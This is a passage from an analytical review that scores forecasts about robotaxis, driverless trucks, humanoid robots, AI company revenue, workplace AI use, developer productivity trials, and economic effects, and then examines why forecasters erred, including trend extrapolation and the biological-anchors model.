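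The most detailed figures come from California, where a regulator collects them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September 2026, up by half from a year earlier. Ridership dipped over the summer, after safety incidents led Waymo to stop using freeways for more than two months. From July to September, the cars drove 48% of their miles with no passenger.

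The same figures help to show how independent the cars are. In those three months, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles:

33,300,000 ÷ 161,824 ≈ 206 miles between stops

In January, Brooks had written that people believed remote help was necessary every few miles. The California rate is far lower, although it may leave out advice to cars that did not stop. A service that needs help about four times per 100 rides is not fully driverless as the term was used in 2017, but each remote employee can look after many cars.

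Tesla's record shows that a forecast can be much too early and still come true later. In October 2025 Musk said that the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. The next month he said instead that the fleet would double, to about 60 cars. All the cars carried a safety monitor at the time. Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin cars seemed to be driving without monitors by August 2026.

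Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The fleet averaged roughly 100,000 miles a week over that period, while Waymo was driving about 2.6 million a week in California alone.

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis would still have been wrong if his waiting time were tripled, as Todd's rule for company leaders allows. He gave himself at most 20 months, and tripling that moves the deadline to the spring of 2024, when Tesla had no robotaxi service.

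Tesla could still catch up with Waymo. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) explains that Tesla uses a single learned system to turn camera images into driving, and hopes this will let it enter new cities faster than Waymo. Wayve, a British company with a similar approach, has driven through 90 cities in 90 days. But driving through a city once is much easier than running a taxi service there every day with nobody at the wheel.

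### Trucks

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2027 for machines that could do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a person. Their forecasts varied unusually little by where they had studied. The median was about 10 years for those who had studied in Asia, 11 for North America and 13 for Europe, although the same groups' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were decades apart.

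In the spring of 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software still did the driving. It later added routes in the south-western United States. It aimed to have a little over 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, in a country with about two million heavy-truck drivers.

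The question was about feasibility, not adoption, so the number of trucks does not settle it. But the job also includes city streets, snow, loading yards and roadside repairs, and Aurora started with the easiest part, long stretches of highway in a mild climate. The 2027 forecast could still come true, but it looks likely to be too early, by a smaller margin than the carmakers' forecasts were.

### Brooks's scorecard

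On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. In most of them he names a year before which something will not happen, and in some he also names a year by which it will. The latest positions below draw on his January scorecard and his summer 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Event | Brooks's dates | Position in 2026 |
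|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo is in 15 US cities |
| A major city reserves an area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | No city has plans to |
| A laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None, by Brooks's count |
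| A robot in use carries parcels from van to hallway | Not before 2028 | No convincing demonstration, by his count |
| A robot in use gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | None |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. This seems fair for robots. He expected slow progress in handling parcels and helping elderly people when many companies were promising rapid progress, and robots have improved even more slowly than he expected.

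However, the format of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better than it is. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 comes true if it happens in 2029, in 2060 or never. It can fail only if progress is faster than he thought, so a forecaster can get a perfect record by naming late enough dates. Only the predictions with a final year can fail whether progress is too fast or too slow, and Brooks now expects the one for 2031 to fail.

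His strict definition of "driverless" also helps his record. He predicted that no Waymo-style service would pick up and drop off passengers almost anywhere before 2032, but San Francisco had one by 2024. He doesn't count this as an error, because Waymo uses remote staff. That is reasonable, since he was answering people who had promised cars that wouldn't need such help. But for passengers who want to know when an empty car will collect them, his date was about eight years too late.

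In the summer he relaxed the definition in his prediction about 50 cities, and he is still likely to be right. Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027 for the prediction to fail.

His recent short-term forecasts about cars have been too cautious. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten US cities that year, and it had reached 15 by October. He also wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. Eight months later its Cybercab was on the road, as TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports, although on a small scale.

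### How many humanoids companies have sold

Banks initially forecast too few sales of humanoid robots and later raised their figures, while Musk forecast too many and repeatedly lowered his.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About 350,000 shipped in 2035 | 1.4 million in 2035 (February 2024) |
| Morgan Stanley | 14,000 sold in China in 2026 | 28,000 in 2026 (early 2026) |
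| Musk, on Tesla's robot Optimus | Several thousand built in 2025 and about 50,000 in 2026 | No significant production before the end of 2026 (January 2026) |

According to China Today, Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, or 84.7% of the world market, which implies a world total of about 17,000. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, partly because firms disagree about which machines are humanoid. By China Today's figures, shipments in 2025 had already passed Morgan Stanley's first forecast for 2026.

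It is much too early to judge Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035. Shipments would have to grow by about 55% a year to rise from 17,000 robots in 2025 to 1.4 million in 2035. They grew much faster than that in 2025, multiplying several times over, but few industries have sustained 55% annual growth for a decade.

Shipments are also a poor measure of how much work the robots do. A robot that a laboratory buys to study walking counts as a shipment, but the purchase isn't evidence that the robot can replace a worker. The Chinese company Unitree, one of the largest makers, earned about three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from research and education, and less than a tenth from industry. Many other humanoids greet visitors, dance at events or collect training data.

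Factory trials have been small. The American company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months, in about 1,250 hours of operation. The robots did one repetitive job and averaged only about 72 parts an hour. Another American company, Agility Robotics, reported in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia.

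Musk had expected the first large-scale use of Optimus to be in Tesla's own factories. In June 2024 he told shareholders that more than 1,000 of the robots would be working there in 2025. In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of work in the factories. Tesla had probably built a few hundred at most, though a year earlier he had expected several thousand.

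Humanoid robots have made less progress in homes. Brooks cites a prediction by the head of one humanoid robot company that 10% of US households will have a humanoid robot by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than 750 times the number that manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025. In August 2026 the Chinese newspaper People's Daily, which has reason to promote the industry, described housekeeping and care robots as "still in the pilot and validation phase".

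## Forecasts of AI revenue, use and economic effects

Forecasters greatly underestimated how much revenue AI companies would earn, and slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. They overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers in early 2025 and how many Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem. Most forecasts about economic growth and jobs cover dates that are still years away.

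### Revenue

AI companies often report annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. All the figures below are of this kind.

| Forecaster | Companies | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest entrants (median) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 | The leading company | End of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
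| AI 2027 | The largest company | September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | Frontier AI companies | End of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet due |

The AI Digest entrants had a poor starting point. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but this used OpenAI's figure for August 2024. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If entrants reached their forecasts by multiplying the number they saw, the median implies this growth:

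16 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 3.4

Applying the same growth to the correct starting point gives

3.4 × 6.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

The forecast would then have been $5.8 billion higher, reducing the $14.4 billion miss by 40%. Epoch AI's estimate is lower. Many entrants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which would have reduced the miss by 22%. By either estimate, most of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8 times.

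Some entrants may have forecast revenue for the whole of 2025, which would be lower than annualised revenue. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 were unclear. This misreading is unlikely to explain much, because anyone who multiplied the survey's annualised starting figure would get an annualised forecast.

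Seven forecasters made almost the same error on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). Their median was $15.7 billion, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. The result was just above that range.

Revenue has also exceeded the forecast in AI 2027, although events have mostly moved more slowly than in the scenario. Valuations lagged behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that its leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI reached that value in October.

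By late October 2026, Todd thought revenue might fall short of the $225 billion forecast but still be within its stated interval. This is the only revenue forecast in the table that might turn out too optimistic.

### Use at work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market question based on the panel's question. The actual share in 2025 was 5.7%, according to Todd.

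The data come from a quarterly survey by three economists, which asks working-age adults how much they use AI. On its current figures, AI assisted 4.1% of working hours in late 2024, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, so a forecast of 4% for 2025 would mean no growth. The panellists may not have intended that, because they answered before the 2024 results were revised. St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) carries a notice that the results were revised because the order of the survey's questions had changed. Part of the panel's error may therefore come from a change in measurement.

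The forecast for 2027 looks better. The share reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in about a year and a half. Another rise of that size would bring it to 8.5% at the end of 2027, and the same percentage growth would bring it to nearly 10%. The experts forecast 8%, a little below both figures, and Todd forecast 12%, which is above them.

Many people use AI at work, but most of them use it for a small part of the job. In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28% in the third quarter of 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Fewer than 3% of individual job tasks reach 50% adoption.

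### A trial with software developers

The clearest case of forecasters expecting too much from AI comes from a randomised trial by METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

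Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

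Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which AI can increase without saving anyone time. Here the developers had fixed the tasks before the draw, and the researchers measured the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Economists and machine-learning experts also forecast the result. The last column applies each percentage to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

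| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

AI slowed the developers down, but even afterwards they believed it had made them faster. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', although the experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or more for an accurate answer. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

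Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI, and so may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to offer them.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked knowledge of the project that nobody had written down.

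Several of these factors would not apply to a beginner, or to someone starting a small program from nothing. In two earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks, AI cut the time taken by 21% and 56%. The experts' forecasts fall between those results, which suggests the experts may have applied findings from easier settings.

The sample of sixteen developers is also small, and the confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The trial is good evidence that the forecasts were wrong for these people and tools, but weak evidence about programmers in general.

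### METR's later results

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. AI now seemed to save time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

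Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR thinks both probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

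The developers' original forecast of a 24% saving was wrong about the tools of early 2025, but it falls well within the range for the returning group, so it may have come true within a year.

People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When they were asked how many times more valuable it made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not need the chart.

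METR doubts these figures too. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

Respondents forecast that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 in March 2026. That forecast is not yet due, and scoring it properly will require more evidence than another round of self-reports.

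In November 2026, METR tried a study design that did not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so it did not measure how much either would help someone who had been working without AI.

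METR has also examined the pace of work inside Anthropic, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

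### Growth and productivity

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary enormously. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collect many of them and add a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In the table, total factor productivity means the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain.

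| Forecaster | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Total factor productivity grows 0.07 percentage points a year faster | Near term |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP is 1.5% higher because of AI | By 2035 |
| OECD | Labour productivity grows 0.4 to 1.3 points a year faster in countries with high exposure to AI | Ten years |
| Median respondent in each of the five groups | GDP grows 2.5% a year, against about 2% in standard forecasts | Medium term |

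None of these forecasts is due yet, so none has failed. National productivity figures also cannot yet show which is closest. Productivity growth varies from year to year by far more than 0.07 percentage points, so the effect Acemoglu forecasts would be undetectable in these figures. Even an effect near the top of the OECD's range would be hard to separate from other causes.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. Most of the recent rise in US productivity growth came before generative AI was widely used.

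The survey of AI use gives a rough upper estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth. Workers reported that AI saved them 1.6% of their hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If they produced as much in the saved time as in the rest of their working day, AI would have added somewhat under 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. That would be close to the bottom of the OECD's range and about five times Acemoglu's figure. But the estimate relies on workers' own estimates of the time saved, which the developers in METR's study got badly wrong, and some workers may have used the time to rest.

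Spending on data centres counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not AI raises productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Companies import most of the equipment, and imports do not add to US output. Higher interest rates also discouraged other investment, such as housing.

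Share prices rose along with the building boom, making households richer and encouraging them to spend. Including this effect doubles the gain to about 0.6% of GDP. Furman warns that this estimate comes from one model. It also excludes any improvement in productivity, and he calls the signs of such an improvement "debatable and not large".

Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Most forecasters agreed, and they have been right so far. But this was easy to predict over such a short period, since even technologies that later transformed the economy had little effect on GDP in their first few years.

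### Jobs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known forecast about employment. In 2025 he suggested that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. So far, unemployment has stayed far below that range. Furman describes an economy that was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, and estimates that the data-centre and stock-market booms lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. But the forecast runs until 2030, and because Amodei said only that AI could have this effect, even a low rate in 2030 would not clearly refute him.

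AI may already be affecting young workers. Karger and colleagues cite a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other groups. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so it might have had another cause. Wages in the exposed sectors had not fallen. Carollo and colleagues judge the overall effects on the labour market to be small and mixed, and expect most of the change to come later.

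Karger and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if AI could outperform people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, experts expected annual growth of around 4% and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. If AI does not reach that level by 2030, slow growth in 2050 will not show that these forecasts were wrong.

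### Public concern

The AI Digest entrants expected AI to become a much more prominent public issue in 2025 than it did. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The entrants' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

Some entrants forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about safety would alarm the public, but they were wrong, at least for that year. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a small round number. If so, the gap between 2% and 0.6% is weak evidence about their reasoning.

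The question is also a poor measure of worry, because it leaves out anyone who is very anxious about AI but more anxious about prices or crime. The result is good evidence that AI had not become a leading political issue by the end of 2025, but not that people were relaxed about it.

### Does adoption lag behind ability?

One explanation for this mixed record is that a technology can improve much faster than the economy can absorb it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each step, so a jump in test scores need not bring a similar jump in economic output. They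 expect the large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity.

Tests on real work support the first part of this argument. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support this, except that customers' spending grew faster than either group had predicted. This revenue is the main counterexample to Patel's claim, because companies do not usually pay tens of billions of dollars for something they cannot use.

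Revenue has grown much faster than use, though. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew nearly sixteenfold, from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion in July 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of US working hours in which people used AI rose by about half. Some of the revenue came from outside the US, but much of the difference probably comes from customers who spend far more than before, especially on coding agents. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

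The revenue is also small compared with the economy. By Furman's figures, US GDP is about $34 trillion, so $100 billion is 0.3% of it. Forecasters could therefore be wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still be right that GDP would hardly change.

Revenue growth shows that some customers can adopt AI very quickly, and anyone who expected weak sales because of the argument about slow adoption was wrong. But 20 months is too short to properly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the whole economy. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle that question either. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth and employment was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

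## Why forecasters went wrong

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics and overestimated it in driving, so a general bias toward caution or enthusiasm cannot explain their record. Several specific mistakes explain parts of it. The evidence for these mistakes ranges from measured growth rates to forecasters' recollections.

### Scores that stop at 100%

Benchmark scores typically rise slowly while almost every question is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. A straight line through two early scores is therefore likely to be too low for the middle of the climb, and it eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid both problems by converting each score p into log-odds before drawing the line:

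log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 2% becomes −3.9 and 98% becomes +3.9. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to scores.

There is also a theoretical reason to use log-odds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics benchmarks using a standard statistical model of tests. In that model, the log-odds of an AI system answering a question correctly are a(θ − b), where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability grows at a constant rate, so do the log-odds for each question. A benchmark mixes questions of many difficulties, so the log-odds of its overall score follow this pattern only roughly.

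Todd admits not fully appreciating that a jump from 2% to 4% is about as big as a jump from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two jumps are 0.71 and 0.81. Doubling a score is a similar-sized jump only when scores are low, since going from 40% to 80% is a jump of 1.79.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of line can matter. Suppose someone at the start of 2026 wanted to forecast the best score nine months later. It had risen from 2.0% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, or by 3.516 in log-odds. Treating that period as one year, three-quarters of the same rise gives:

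Straight line: 40.7 + ¾ × 38.7 ≈ 70%

Log-odds line: −0.376 + ¾ × 3.516 ≈ 2.26, which converts back to about 91%

AI reached 94% by September 2026, so the log-odds line looks far better. But the starting score matters just as much. OpenAI announced o3's results partway through AI Digest's forecasting survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). People who started their lines from o3's score would have got much lower answers.

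| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 18.7%, o3 in Epoch AI's tests | 57% | 61% |
| 24%, o3 in OpenAI's test | 53% | 55% |

A trend line that starts from 2.0% includes o3's jump, so extending it means assuming that similar jumps will keep coming. A line that starts from 24% leaves out that jump and extends only the slower progress of the following year. In the second case, using a straight line or an S-shaped curve makes little difference, because the curve is almost straight in the middle.

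The log-odds method also fails badly on the older MATH benchmark. The best score there rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% with Minerva about 11 months later. Extending that trend for another year gives 98% with a straight line and 95% with log-odds, but the actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%. Both projections were too high because no jump like Minerva's followed that year.

Another weakness of the FrontierMath comparison is that it mixes two versions of the benchmark. The scores up to the end of 2025 come from the first version, while the 94% came after a major correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three original tiers and removed five. If it had been impossible to earn any marks on those 128 problems, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 57%, and 40.7% would have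 meant solving 71% of the remaining problems. That assumption is extreme, since some faults were probably minor. Still, part of the rise from 41% to 94% may have come from correcting the test, and the close match with the log-odds line may be luck.

Straight-line thinking was probably not the main cause of the low FrontierMath forecasts. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered in the summer of 2025, the record score had risen from 2% to 19% in about nine months. A straight line through those scores gives about 50% for the end of 2026, compared with Todd's forecast of 32%, and over 70% for the end of 2027, compared with the median expert's 55%. Todd and the experts expected progress to slow down, perhaps because they thought o3's jump was a one-off.

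### The faster trend after 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies began releasing reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning. The size of the change in the index is uncertain because the estimates from before 2023 are rough.

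In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out to be too slow. On the index, halfway would be 11.5 points a year. After two years at the faster pace, a forecast at that rate would be 7 points too low, or almost half a year behind.

A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely can reasonably predict the midpoint between them, because that minimises the expected squared error. But this central estimate will be wrong whichever trend continues, and the forecaster can show this only by giving an interval wide enough to include both.

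Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a similar error and published the arithmetic in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 5 hours. If time horizons double every d months, the figure a year later is

5 × 2^(12/d) hours

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
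|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 3.9 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised it slightly because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated that the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, and in March it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a bug. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra raised her end-of-year estimate to over 100 hours.

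She concluded that she should have extended the trend from the previous year instead of the previous seven. This rule would have improved her forecast, but it would also have produced the overestimate for MATH in 2023, and the FrontierMath forecasts made just after o3's jump were slightly too high.

A fairer way to choose between trends is to test them on data they were not fitted to. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

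The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on that kind of work. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. A forecaster who applied the faster trend to everything could therefore have expected too much progress in other areas. The test for acceleration also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a separate trend line for reasoning models before they existed.

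The index did support one fairly good forecast. In January 2026, Cotra projected in Planned Obsolescence that it would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, which she calculated would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath. She lowered this to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. Her forecast was still too low, but it was much closer than the panel's, partly because she already knew the 2025 results.

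### Biological anchors

Cotra also produced the most influential timeline of the early 2020s. Her 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. It started from the roughly 10²³ calculations used to train GPT-3, then the most advanced language model. To estimate how many AGI would need, Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain and all the calculations that animal brains had performed during evolution. She then estimated how long developers would take to close the gap, which gave a median date in the early 2050s.

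The supply side of the model uses effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If an improved method halves the calculations needed to reach a given ability, effective compute doubles even with the same chips.

Cotra assumed in her Bio Anchors model that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a 2025 report by John Crox. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

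A simplified version of the model shows how much each assumption matters. The review describes the gap as about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At a constant growth rate, the time needed to close it is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

The table starts from Cotra's implied growth in actual computing power, which is 3.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.8 times a year.

| Assumptions | Growth from more computing | Growth from better methods | Years to close the gap |
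|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 |
| Methods corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 |

Correcting the figure for better methods removes nine years of the delay, and correcting the figure for computing power removes about one more. Cotra's full model gave a later date than this simplified one. When Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

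The figure for better methods came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the amount of computing a network needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had halved every 16 months. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found that efficiency can improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra assumed an even slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found, reasoning that researchers could work directly on image recognition but not on AGI. Without that adjustment, methods would have improved 1.7-fold a year, and the simplified model would still give 18 years.

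Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main one. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out soon afterwards, mainly to support a different objection. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that methods were improving faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for each growth rate. A range would have given early dates more probability. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as soon as the typical forecaster now expects.

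The growth rates were wrong by a measurable amount, although the estimate of 200% is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from systems that differ in both size and method. The error in the AGI date cannot be measured yet, because AGI has not arrived. The review calls the date about 20 years too late because informed opinion now favours earlier ones.

The amount of computing that AGI needs is also unconfirmed. Cotra estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that those comparisons would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2020. If the estimate is badly wrong, correcting the growth rates will not make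 the forecast date for AGI right.

### Habits of generalist forecasters

Generalist forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and move away from it only for a good reason. This works well on most questions. Suppose two people each forecast 20 possible changes, and one gives every change a 5% chance while the other gives every change 30%. Their Brier scores depend on how many changes happen:

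| Changes that happen | Score for 5% each | Score for 30% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

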